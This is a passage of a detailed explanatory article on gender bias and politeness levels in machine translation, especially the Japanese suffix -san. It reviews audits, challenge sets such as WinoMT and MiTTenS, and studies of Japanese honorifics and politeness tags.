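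Wording had its largest effect in Korean, which resembles Japanese in grammar and levels of politeness. *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao. Each of 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions appeared in four versions, making 4,236 sentences. The versions referred to the person as either *kyay*, an informal word for someone of the speaker's age or younger, or *ku salam* ("the person"), which is more formal, with or without the polite verb ending *-yo*.

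| Share translated as feminine | *kyay* (informal) | *ku salam* (formal) | Without *-yo* | With *-yo* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 20.3% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| Naver Papago | 19.2% | 0.1% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Kakao | 3.2% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Neutral translations made up 0.33% or less of each of these groups, so nearly all the rest were masculine. With *ku salam*, all three services made more than 99% of the sentences masculine. Cho and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest this may be because formal Korean appears mostly in news, reports and academic papers, which mention men more often.

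The two expressions differ in more than formality, because *ku* on its own is also the Korean word for "he". A translator trained on many examples of *ku* paired with "he" might therefore associate *ku salam* with "he" too. The Japanese *ano hito* similarly means "that person", and Google Translate gave it no feminine pronouns either. The zero for Japanese may therefore come partly from this phrase rather than from anything general about translation out of Japanese.

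The polite ending *-yo* offers a test of whether politeness alone, which -san also conveys, makes a translation more masculine. It made almost no difference in Google Translate or Kakao. Papago's feminine share nearly halved, but its figures are unreliable. The overall feminine share should be the same whether the 4,236 sentences are divided by formality, politeness or subject matter. It is for Google and Kakao, but for Papago it is 9.7%, 11.6% and 5.0% respectively. Papago may have given different answers when the team resubmitted the same sentences.

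### Chatbots and newer systems

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, also often adds gender when it translates text that gives none. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, tested it mainly on Bengali, whose pronouns carry no gender. They put 50 common occupations into a template and ran the test on ten days, in a new session each time. ChatGPT wrote "he" for 29 occupations and "she" for 11 on every day. It wrote "he/she" for six, including lawyer and officer. The pronouns for the other four, including chef and janitor, varied during the first three days and then stayed the same.

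The test was repeated once in each of five other languages, with help from a native speaker. "He" appeared for 39 of the 50 occupations in translations from Farsi, Tagalog and Turkish, 38 from Malay and 35 from Thai. "They" never appeared in translations from any of the six languages.

Ghosh and Caliskan then wrote 64 short Bengali passages in which someone gets up, does something and goes to work, and the next sentence gives the person's occupation. When the person cooked, cleaned or read a book, ChatGPT wrote "she" whatever the occupation, even for a doctor who cooked breakfast. The activity always came before the occupation, and its effect might have been weaker in the reverse order. Still, the result shows that other details can outweigh the occupation, so tests that use only lists of occupations may not predict how a translator handles longer texts.

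Their test of translation from English into Bengali is closer to the problem of -san, because Bengali has both an ordinary pronoun, *shey*, and a respectful one, *tini*. Given ten pairs of English sentences such as "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher", ChatGPT used *tini* for the man and *shey* for the woman every time, though nothing in the English indicated a difference in respect.

In the blogger's screenshot from a year later, ChatGPT used "they" when translating from Japanese. The blogger suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to do this. The two tests used different languages and sentences, and probably different versions of the model, so the different results may not reflect progress.

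More recent publications don't always test recent systems. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) used 3,950 items in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani, but tested a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Many of the items introduce a man and a woman and then refer to one of them with a neutral pronoun, without revealing which. In one, the king is Muslim, the queen is Christian, and "he or she" is kind. Google Translate and GPT-4 chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones in contexts of leadership and professional success. Every system scored close to zero on leaving the gender open.

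*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, March 2026) covers newer models. It tested 15 systems on translating 1,827 Basque sentences into Spanish and French. The systems included Google Translate, three local Basque services, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 15 favoured masculine forms. Occupations that came out much too masculine included housekeeper, tailor, receptionist, cashier and hairdresser, each at least 86% female in the Basque Country. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

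The systems still differed in how closely they followed the labour market. Murillo and colleagues calculated the correlation between the percentage of women in each occupation and the percentage of feminine translations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. For Spanish, GPT-5 scored 0.49, Google Translate 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.19. A high correlation doesn't mean the percentages are right, because a system that used the feminine for 20% of nurses, 10% of teachers and 1% of plumbers would score high while translating most nurses as men.

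A masculine noun in Spanish or French is also weaker evidence than "Mr." or "he" in English. Both languages conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so a careful human translator might choose it too, whereas "Mr. Tanaka" can only be a man. The same team made a second test set, for translation into Basque, to see whether quality fell when the Spanish or English source was about a woman. Most differences were small and not statistically significant.

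GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer their makers' newest models. The 2025 and 2026 audits did not include Japanese, Korean or Chinese, so the latest Japanese outputs in this body of work are the blogger's screenshots from 2024. The problem probably has not disappeared, since masculine forms persisted in the Basque tests, but those tests cannot be used to estimate how often a current system writes "Mr." for -san.

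### From test sentences to ordinary text

An audit is useful because it records the translation a member of the public would have received. It needs no access to the model, and anyone can repeat it. However, generalising from the test sentences is difficult.

A percentage from an occupation list doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary documents. The 2018 audit gave "pile-driver operator" the same weight as "physician", though far fewer people need to translate it. Production, repair and construction jobs made up 423 of the 1,019 titles (42%), and men do most of that work in the United States. The same software would probably have produced more feminine pronouns for a list with more jobs from schools and hospitals. Ordinary text also gives names for many of the people it mentions, or makes their gender clear from context.

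Template sentences also need to be neutral in the source language, and some are not. Prates and colleagues give the Hungarian example *ő egy ápolónő*, which Google Translate turned into "she's a nurse". The ending *-nő* means "woman", so "she" was correct. Farkas and Németh removed such words from their list. Using the same template as the earlier audit, they found that 21% of the pronouns were feminine, compared with 37% of the Hungarian pronouns classified in 2018. Google's system may have shifted toward masculine pronouns in those two years, or the lists may account for the whole difference, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

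Natural-sounding Japanese sentences are also hard to fit into a template, because they usually have a name with a suffix or no subject at all. Repeating "that person" a thousand times tests only that phrase. The blogger replies to this kind of criticism that a system that translates an odd sentence should still offer a choice of pronouns. That is a reasonable demand on the developer, but odd sentences are still a poor sample of ordinary Japanese.

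The name of a service also doesn't fully identify what someone tested. Google Translate and ChatGPT change without notice, and most of these audits could record only a date. The 2018 paper gives two, April and August. Results can also differ on the same day depending on how the user submits the text. When Google began to show both pronouns for single Hungarian sentences, its document translation still gave only one. A translator who tests a sentence on the website could therefore conclude that the problem is solved, then upload a 50-page report and get "he" throughout.

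Audits can't establish why a translator chose a pronoun, and the output doesn't show how close the model came to choosing a different one. Cho and colleagues point to formal writing, and Farkas and Németh point to the larger number of masculine words online. Murillo and colleagues add that the masculine is the grammatical default in Spanish and French. These explanations are all plausible, but none of the teams could examine the training text of the commercial services they tested.

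### The choice of yardstick

To call an output biased, an auditor has to say what an unbiased one would look like. The audits use different standards, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Japanese and Finnish in the 2018 results are a good example:

| Standard | Japanese | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | No feminine pronouns at all | 38% of the gendered pronouns are feminine |
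| Feminine as often as women hold the jobs (35.9%) | 0% of translations | 34.4% of translations |
| No gender added | 24.4% of translations | 0% of translations |

Finnish does far better by the first two standards and almost matches the American workforce, but it fails the third completely, and Japanese does better on that one.

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but a translator could achieve them by tossing a coin for each sentence. It could also call all nurses, teachers and secretaries "she" and all doctors, engineers and managers "he", as long as the two groups were the same size. Farkas and Németh attribute this standard to Cho and colleagues, which is not quite right. The Korean study used an index that puts neutral translations first:

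P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

Here p_w, p_m and p_n are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. The index is 1 if every translation is neutral, 0.5 if half are feminine and half masculine, and 0 if all are masculine or all are feminine. Averaged over seven overlapping groups of sentences, it was 0.30 for Google Translate, 0.25 for Papago and 0.12 for Kakao. Cho and colleagues warn that a higher score can come from stereotyping, because a system that starts to write "she" for nurses moves closer to an even split. For the classified pronouns of the 2018 audit, the formula gives 0.52 for Japanese, where none of the pronouns was "she", and 0.48 for Finnish.

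Auditors can use employment shares to test a narrower question, whether the software guesses worse than someone who knows the labour market. This checks the common defence that a translator only reflects society, but the auditor must choose which society's figures to use. Prates and colleagues used American figures for all 12 languages, including Japanese. Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and American figures, arguing that a model's training text could come from either language. Google's error rate was 35% against the Hungarian figures and 44% against the American ones, partly because the American data covered fewer occupations. For a Japanese company's documents, Japanese figures would make more sense, and those for the company's own industry would be better still.

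Ratios based on employment can also exaggerate bias. The Basque study used a score called GRAPE, which divides the share of masculine translations by the share of men in the job and subtracts 1. Housekeepers scored 23.4 in Spanish. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so a system that always used the masculine would score about 27.6 for them, but the same system would score 1 for an occupation split evenly between women and men. A high score therefore reflects how rare men are in an occupation as well as how the software translates.

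The third standard, adding no gender, fits -san best, because English can leave gender open too. Even Prates and colleagues, who judged Google against employment figures, accepted neutral translation as a valid aim where the target language allows it. The standard is less suitable for Spanish or French, which offer fewer neutral forms. It also applies only where the text leaves gender open. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing every pronoun with "the person" would discard information whenever the context reveals someone's gender.

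Researchers who accept this standard still disagree about which words meet it. Ghosh and Caliskan count "they" as the correct translation and "he/she" as only a partial success. Zahraei and Emami use "one" in their model answers because "they" can be plural, but this produces sentences few people would write, such as "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." The blogger would prefer several translations, since "they" can also misgender a person who wants to be called "he" or "she".

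Unlike an audit of pronouns, an audit of titles would also need to check whether the translation stays polite. "Tanaka" and "Tanaka-san" are equally neutral about gender, but only "Tanaka-san" keeps the politeness, so an audit that scored gender alone would give full credit to a translator that dropped the suffix.

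## Controlled tests where the text settles the gender

Controlled tests use text that makes each person's gender clear, so a wrong gender in the translation can't be blamed on missing information. Researchers usually write the sentences themselves, as a "challenge set" designed to isolate one kind of mistake. Most challenge sets for gender translate from English, and the few challenge sets that translate from Japanese mainly test other things.

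### One WinoMT sentence

The usual starting point is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. One of its sentences is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." "Her" has to mean the doctor, since the nurse is giving the help. The sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender. Spanish normally marks gender on both nouns, so a correct translation begins with *la doctora*. A translation that uses *el doctor* and *la enfermera* follows the stereotype and gets the doctor's gender wrong.

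The set has 3,888 sentences of this type, taken from two older collections that tested whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. The pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. Half of the gendered pairings match a stereotype about the job, based on US labour statistics, and half go against it. People agree on whom the pronouns refer to about 95% of the time.

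Software identifies the gender used in the translation. A word-alignment program first finds the Spanish words that correspond to "the doctor". A grammar analyser then uses the article and the ending to label the noun masculine or feminine. If the label matches the English pronoun, the translation counts as correct. The method needs no human reference translation, so the same sentences can test any language with a good analyser. When native speakers labelled samples of the output, they agreed with the software 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time.

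### What the three scores measure

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the job has the right gender. The second score, ΔG, is the gap between genders. It subtracts the F1 score for women from the F1 score for men, where F1 combines two percentages:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a test has 100 men and 100 women, and a translator uses masculine forms for 90 of the men and 60 of the women. Accuracy is 65%, because 90 men and 40 women are translated correctly. For men, recall is 90%, but precision is only 60%, because 90 of the 150 masculine translations refer to men, so F1 is 72. For women, recall is 40%, precision is 80% and F1 is 53, so ΔG is about 19.

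The third score, ΔS, is the F1 score for stereotyped jobs minus the F1 score for counter-stereotyped ones. Together, ΔG and ΔS distinguish a masculine default from stereotyping, even when both produce the right gender about half the time. A translator that made everyone masculine would have a large ΔG and a ΔS of zero. One that made every nurse a woman and every doctor a man, regardless of the pronoun, would have a ΔG near zero and a very large ΔS.

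Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two academic models on translation from English into eight languages. A few of the results show how different the errors can be:

| Service and target language | Accuracy | ΔG (men minus women) | ΔS (stereotyped minus counter-stereotyped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, Hebrew | 53.7% | 7.9 | 37.8 |
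| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Every service did better in every language tested when the person's gender fitted the stereotype for the job. Even Microsoft's German, which had the highest accuracy of any combination of service and language and did equally well on men and women, did much better when the stereotype fitted. SYSTRAN's Arabic errors came mostly from defaulting to the masculine. Its accuracy was 47.0%, the same as a translator would get by making everybody masculine.

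### What "pretty" changes

Stanovsky and colleagues then put "handsome" before each man's job title and "pretty" before each woman's, and ran Google Translate again. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian.

In one test sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google's system correctly translated "she" into Spanish as *ella*, but it did not connect the pronoun to the baker and made the baker masculine, *el panadero*. When the sentence called the baker "pretty", the translation became the feminine *la panadera bonita*, although "she" had already made the baker's gender clear to a human reader.

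A likely explanation is that "pretty" stands right next to the noun and mostly describes women in ordinary text, whereas using "she" requires working out whom it refers to. Adding adjectives is not a practical remedy, since someone would first have to know who the women are. Adjectives also don't always have the strongest effect. In their Hungarian audit, Farkas and Németh found that occupations affected the pronoun more.

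A word's association with one gender can also cause a mistranslation when the text states the person's gender. *Good, but not always Fair* (Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli, 2023) shows Google Translate translating "sexy dancer" as the feminine Italian *ballerina*, although the sentence called the dancer a boy. With "top dancer", it used the masculine *ballerino*.

Translation into English has the same weakness. In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) wrote up to 3,000 sentences in each of Spanish, French and Italian about couples, such as a lawyer who kisses his husband. The Spanish possessive *su* can mean "his" or "her", but the masculine *el abogado* shows that the lawyer is a man. Google Translate still produced "her husband". The best of three commercial services, Amazon's, was right almost every time when the couple was a man and a woman, but only about half the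 time when both had the same gender. Its near-perfect score for the first group must therefore come partly from using "husband" as a cue for "her", which a test without same-gender couples would have missed.

### Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT on recorded talks

Challenge sets are harder to translate than ordinary text because their designers choose sentences that mislead the software. Piazzolla and colleagues therefore used MuST-SHE, a collection of about 1,000 passages from TED talks for each language pair. In November 2022, they collected Spanish, French and Italian translations of the English passages from Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT, a service for professional translators.

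MuST-SHE marks the gendered words in each human translation and pairs each one with its wrong-gender form. The score is how often the software used the correct form when it produced one of the two. The software chose a different word in 20% to 31% of cases, which were not scored.

Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 77%, with DeepL ahead in all three languages. Masculine words were right about 90% of the time, but feminine words were right at most 66% of the time. Google got fewer than half of the feminine words right in Italian. It scored higher than DeepL on BLEU in Spanish and French despite making more gender errors.

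Much of the gap comes from passages where speakers talk about themselves. "As a scientist, I have access to high-tech equipment" doesn't show that the speaker is a woman. The human translators knew who was speaking, but the software had only the text, and all three services used masculine forms for her. In this group, accuracy for feminine words fell as low as 9.2% (Google, Italian), while for masculine words it reached 94.6% (Google, French). DeepL did better on feminine words but still got only 20% to 37% of them right. Since the text left the gender ambiguous, these errors come from a default and not from a failure to use the text.

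Where the sentence contained a clue such as "she" or "boy", the gap shrank to about 12 points or less, and DeepL's Spanish translations showed no gap. In a passage about a woman standing barefoot in the rain while her house burns, ModernMT correctly gave "barefoot" a feminine ending in Italian, although the word comes 14 words after "she" in the English. By 2022, commercial translation systems were therefore already fairly good at using an explicit clue in natural sentences, though they could still get invented ones wrong.

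### Measuring a model's default

A model can translate a sentence correctly without using the clue to gender. If it always makes librarians feminine, it will be right about every woman librarian whether or not it uses "she". *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* tests for this with pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. In one pair, an analyst consults a librarian because "she" or "he" knows a lot about books. The model gets credit only if it writes *la bibliotecaria* for the woman and *il bibliotecario* for the man. Minimal Pair Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both right.

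The researchers measured the model's default by rewriting the WinoMT sentences with "they" and "them", so that nothing indicated gender, and counting the masculine and feminine forms in the Italian. The share of each is called Prior Bias. Either gender is acceptable in these translations, but a strong preference for one shows the default that a clue has to override when the text contains one.

They tested three versions of one LLM with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three are decoder-only models, meaning a single network processes the prompt and writes the answer. Most chat assistants use this design. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning on translation tasks.

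| Model | Men correct | Women correct | Both sentences of a pair correct | Masculine when there is no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The extra translation text made almost no difference. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women and tripled the share of correct pairs, while accuracy for men fell by about five points. Some loss for men is expected, because a model that always defaults to the masculine gets every man right. Even after tuning, the model failed on nearly two thirds of the pairs. mBART, an older model built for translation, did slightly better, translating 38.5% of pairs correctly, so the newer design alone gave no advantage.

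The researchers also measured attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" or "her" while the model wrote the job was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase came before instruction tuning, when the translations hadn't yet improved. The researchers infer that training on translations helped the model attend to the pronoun, and that instruction tuning helped it use the pronoun in translating. This is a correlation, though, and they could not tell which part of the tuning made the difference.

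The accuracy figures somewhat understate how accurate the translations were, because the scoring software could not detect any gender in 9% to 13% of cases and counted those as errors. The models are also small and several years old, but newer ones can still fail in the same way. In September 2025, when the researchers had ChatGPT translate from English into Italian, it made a housekeeper feminine where the English said "he" and a farmer masculine where it said "she".

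### Separating errors from defaults

*ConGA* tests TowerInstruct and mBART on sentences from TED talks. A linguist labelled every person in the English text as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, gave each one a number, and marked every word in the Italian that showed the person's gender. Translating a feminine person as masculine is an error. A masculine translation of an ambiguous person is acceptable in a single sentence, and is evidence of bias only if it happens much more often than a feminine one.

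| Person in the English text | Outcome in Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman | Masculine (error) | 8 | 25 |
| Man | Masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man | Feminine (error) | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous | Masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous | Feminine | 35 | 29 |

In *ConGA*, TowerInstruct was right 93% of the time when the text identified a woman and the Italian showed her gender, compared with 52% on WinoMT. The difference is probably due mainly to the sentences, since those in WinoMT always include a potentially distracting second person and often use a pronoun that goes against a stereotype. The scoring also differs, because *ConGA* left out nearly 500 labels with no counterpart in the other language, whereas WinoMT counts undetected genders as errors. One linguist did all the labelling for *ConGA*, so there is no measure of how often a second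 would have disagreed.

Where the English was ambiguous, 86% of TowerInstruct's gendered translations and 88% of mBART's were masculine, a default at least as strong as in the "they" sentences. On natural text, such models mostly get the gender right when the text states it and otherwise mostly choose the masculine.

Even when the clue is clear, a model may get the gender right in one part of a sentence and wrong in another. One speaker describes women who had to leave work once they got married because their husbands "wouldn't let them work". Both models gave "married" a feminine ending but then used *li*, the masculine "them", for the same women.

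### Dropped subjects in Japanese

Tests on Japanese mostly measure whether a model can identify an unstated subject. The problem is common in business text. *Designing the Business Conversation Corpus* (2020) reports a check of 322 translated sentences for serious errors, which found 18 wrong pronouns caused by words omitted from the Japanese and 12 errors caused by ambiguous phrases. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, still lists misgendered pronouns among the typical results of dropped subjects.

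*Evaluation Dataset for Zero Pronoun in Japanese to English Translation* (Shimazu, Takase and colleagues, 2020) tests how much earlier text helps a model choose the right pronoun. It has 724 items written from broadcast conversations. Each item has a Japanese sentence with a missing pronoun, up to three earlier sentences, and two English versions that differ in the pronoun. The model passes if it gives the right version a higher probability.

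| Sentences available | All items | Answer one sentence back | Answer two sentences back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, current sentence only | 67.6% | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| Model, with three earlier sentences | 75.0% | 69.2% | 62.3% |
| People, with the earlier sentences | 94.4% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

Context helped the model, but the model stayed far behind people, especially when the answer was further back in the text. Without context, people scored only 49.3% overall, because they could answer "undecidable" and often did.

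Nagata and Morishita (2020), in *A Test Set for Discourse Translation from Japanese to English*, found a larger benefit. They joined the previous sentence to the current one, with a marker between them. On 220 pronoun tests, a dedicated translation model's score rose from 56% to 82%. Its overall BLEU score rose only from 17.87 to 18.07.

One of their items does carry gender from one sentence to the next. In the first sentence, which uses the word *kanojo*, a certain girl is apparently coming to the speaker's school. In the second, the speaker doesn't know when, and both subjects are left out. Given both sentences, the model rated "when she comes" about 12 times as likely as "when you come". Given only the second, it rated "you" nearly three times as likely as "she". (Both ratios assume natural logarithms.) The rejected alternative was "you", not "he", so even this item doesn't test whether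 the model would confuse a woman with a man.

Another item is about Tanaka-san, who did well in the national university entrance exam and will probably apply to the University of Tokyo. Nothing in the two Japanese sentences shows Tanaka's gender. The English translation that the test treats as correct has "Mr. Tanaka" followed by "he", and the wrong one has "I" instead of "he". A model given both sentences therefore gets credit for repeating the test writers' guess that Tanaka is a man. "Mr." is also an odd choice because most people who sit that exam are teenagers. The item tests grammatical person well enough, but it also shows how easily people who know Japanese turn -san into "Mr."

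### Gender stated in another sentence

The closest published test to the -san problem is Google's *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), a collection of passages in 26 languages, including Japanese, for translation into and out of English. Each passage for translation into English has only one person whose gender matters, so software can check the result by looking for "he" or "she". Some passages state the gender only through a noun, such as "aunt" in a typical passage meaning "Sarah is my aunt. I really like her jokes". A wrong translation of it from Bengali has "his jokes".

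Seven systems tested in December 2023 scored between 92.7% and 99.1% overall, with GPT-4 scoring highest. All seven did worse on passages that needed "she" than on those that needed "he". The paper gives no separate score for Japanese, and it reports results for pronouns but not for titles.

Averages this high can hide weak spots. When Robinson and colleagues divided the results by language, gender and type of passage, the lowest score was 66.7% for GPT-4 and 28.6% for NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta. Most of the lowest scores are exact sevenths (28.6% is two out of seven), which suggests that the groups were very small, so the scores can point to a weakness but are a poor guide to its size.

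For five of the seven systems, the hardest passages were Spanish ones in which the clue to gender comes late. One begins with someone arriving immediately and ends by calling that person *una buena bibliotecaria*, a good (female) librarian, so the English translation has to begin with "she" before the clue appears. Titles raise the same problem because "Mr." or "Ms." comes at a person's first mention. If a Japanese report introduces Tanaka-san on page 1 and mentions on page 3 that Tanaka is a mother of two, software that has only the earlier sentences will write the title before it reaches the clue. An LLM that has the whole report could use the later page, but the Spanish results suggest that it may not.

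Longer context therefore often corrects the translation of a Japanese pronoun, as long as the clue is near and the system receives it. There appears to be no published experiment that measures whether it also corrects the title chosen for -san.

### From European languages to "san"

Gender associations probably compete with the clues in Japanese text too, since the models learn in the same way. The percentages from the European tests don't transfer to Japanese, because some differences would raise them and others would lower them.

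A WinoMT sentence has two people for the model to choose between, which makes it harder in that respect than a passage about Tanaka-san, which often has only one. But the Japanese passage is harder in that its clue may be a noun several sentences away, with no pronoun anywhere, while an English WinoMT sentence contains a pronoun. Spanish also drops subjects, but its verb endings show whether the subject is "I", "you" or someone else. Japanese honorific forms sometimes help with that, because they tend to indicate that the subject is "you", as *Zero-pronoun Data Augmentation for Japanese-to-English Translation* points out. They don't help the model choose between "he" and "she".

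The target language also matters. Italian must usually give a librarian a gender, and WinoMT scores that one noun. In English, both the title and the pronoun show Tanaka's gender, and they can disagree, as when Google's Spanish translation used a masculine noun for a baker and then the word for "she". A test with only two permitted answers would also have to count "Tanaka-san" as a failure.

A suitable Japanese test would not be difficult to write. It could use pairs like those in the decoder-only study:

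田中さんは二児の母です。明日来ます。
*Tanaka-san wa niji no haha desu. Ashita kimasu.*

This means "Tanaka-san is a mother of two and is coming tomorrow." Changing 母 (*haha*, "mother") to 父 (*chichi*, "father") alters one character and reverses the correct gender. Using 親 (*oya*, "parent") leaves the gender open, so the translation shows the model's default. "Tanaka-san is my mother's sister" would also work but sounds less natural, since Japanese speakers rarely call an aunt by her family name. The test should score the title and the pronoun separately and accept "Tanaka-san" in all three versions. It should also move the clue further from the name or place it after the name to find the limits of the model's ability to use it.

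## Politeness levels in translation into Japanese

An English sentence rarely shows how polite its Japanese translation should be. Software that translates "Did you read it?" into Japanese therefore has to assume a relationship between the speaker and "you", just as software translating -san into English often assumes a gender.

### "Did you read it?" for a friend, a colleague and a client

| Listener | Japanese | Form |
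|---|---|---|
| A friend | 読んだ？ *Yonda?* | Plain |
| A colleague | 読みましたか。 *Yomimashita ka.* | Polite |
| A client | お読みになりましたか。 *O-yomi ni narimashita ka.* | Respectful, with a polite ending |

None of these versions contains a word for "you" or "it". *Yonda* is the plain past tense of *yomu*, "read". *Yomimashita* uses the past form of the polite ending *-masu*, which shows respect for the listener. The version for the client also puts the verb stem *yomi* inside *o-… ni naru*, a pattern that shows respect for the person who does the reading. The table simplifies a little. Colleagues who are friends would probably use the plain form, and a new employee might use the respectful one to a department head.

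Humble forms lower the person who acts, so a speaker wouldn't use one to say that a client read something. If the client asked the question, the speaker could answer 拝見しました (*haiken shimashita*), which means "I read it", or more literally "I humbly looked at it". Humble forms also cover the speaker's own group, so Tanaka's staff would use *mairimasu* about Tanaka when speaking to a patient.

The four forms involve two separate choices. The choice between plain and polite depends on the listener, while the choice of a respectful or humble verb depends on whose action it is. A student who asks a friend whether their professor has read an essay can say お読みになった？ (*O-yomi ni natta?*), with a respectful verb for the professor and a plain ending for the friend. Both choices also appear in an example from IWSLT's *Special Task on Formality Control for Spoken Language Translation*, a 2022 research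 competition. Someone apologises for a bad meal and suggests going back to ask the chef for another. In the most formal of three Japanese translations, "go back" becomes the respectful *o-modori ni natte*, but "I'm sorry" keeps the merely polite *omoimasu*, because the speaker is the one who feels sorry.

The vocabulary is irregular too. The humble verb *ukagau* can mean "go", "come" or "ask", and "go" has two other humble equivalents. A shorter respectful question, *yomaremashita ka*, conveys less respect than the one in the table and can also mean "Was it read?" *J-UNIMORPH* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of Japanese verb forms, has an average of 118 forms per verb and includes 20 ways of telling someone to eat or not to eat.

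### The commonest form and mixed levels

Nothing in "Did you read it?" favours one of these translations over the others. A longer sentence may contain a hint, such as "sir" or a swear word, but many don't. Without a hint, the model uses whatever form was most common in similar training text.

Feely, Hasler and de Gispert (2019) measured this in *Controlling Japanese Honorifics in English-to-Japanese Neural Machine Translation*, for dedicated translation models trained on four collections of text. They used software to sort Japanese sentences into three politeness levels, the highest of which combined respectful and humble forms. The percentages below are shares of the training text. The numbers in brackets are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for how well an ordinary model's output matched the politeness level of the human translation.

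| Training text | Plain | Polite | Respectful or humble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed web text | 41.5% (0.59) | 56.9% (0.82) | 1.6% (0.29) |
| Scientific abstracts | 87.6% (0.95) | 11.2% (0.67) | 1.2% (0.19) |
| Film and television subtitles | 80.7% (0.85) | 18.3% (0.50) | 0.9% (0.28) |
| Wikipedia articles about Kyoto | 90.9% (0.93) | 8.4% (0.41) | 0.7% (0.00) |

In every row, the most common level has the best score and the rarest has the worst. The model trained on web text did best with polite sentences, and the other three did best with plain ones. The same English sentence could therefore be translated at a different politeness level depending on which training text the developer used.

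A system that translates each sentence separately can also change politeness level partway through a message. "Did you read it? The deadline is Friday" might become 読んだ？締め切りは金曜日です。 (*Yonda? Shimekiri wa kin'yōbi desu.*), where the question is casual but the statement is polite. Some plain verbs are correct in a polite text, though. In the earlier example *Tanaka-san wa ashita kuru to iimashita*, *kuru* can stay plain because only the main verb at the end needs the polite ending.

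Commercial systems often mixed politeness levels a few years ago. Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022), in *CoCoA-MT*, asked professional translators to label the output of two unnamed systems for 300 English passages. The first system wrote plain Japanese for 42.2% of the passages and polite Japanese for 29.0%. The second wrote polite Japanese for 73.8% and plain for only 1.7%. The level was inconsistent or a necessary marker was missing in 24.2% of cases for the first system and 20.0% for the second, compared with 2.7% to 13.5% for five other target languages.

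Each passage had at most 40 words and came without the surrounding conversation, so these figures cover inconsistency within a sentence or two. A long document gives a system many more chances to change politeness level. However, the passages came from online chats, phone calls and customer service, so some of the first system's variation between passages may have been appropriate.

### Politeness tags

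One remedy is to let the user choose the level of politeness. Researchers proposed politeness settings for rule-based translation software in the 1990s, and SYSTRAN offered one by 2004. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) developed a version for neural networks in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*. They worked on German, where "you" is *du* among friends and *Sie* in polite speech.

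The researchers trained their model on 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles. Software labelled 1.09 million of the German sentences as familiar and 0.48 million as polite, mainly from their pronouns and commands. The researchers then added a tag for the politeness level to the end of the matching English sentences, so the model learned to associate the tag with the German forms. When translating, a user adds the tag for the level they want.

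The researchers tagged only half of the labelled sentences, so that the model would still work without a tag. They also put random tags on half of the sentences that had no familiar or polite form. This taught the model to ignore a tag where it made no difference, so a user could apply one tag to a whole document.

The test used 2,000 English sentences with "you" or a related word. With the polite tag, only 64 translations were still familiar, and with the familiar tag, only 28 were polite. Some exceptions made sense, such as "You foolish boy", which stayed familiar even with the polite tag, since few people would say it politely.

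In the test, the model's output also drifted towards the more common form. Among sentences that were either polite or familiar, human translators used the familiar form in 67%, while the model without a tag used it in 81%. BLEU fell from 20.7 to 17.9 when every sentence had the polite tag, because most of the human translations were familiar. It rose to 23.9 when each tag matched the human translation of that sentence.

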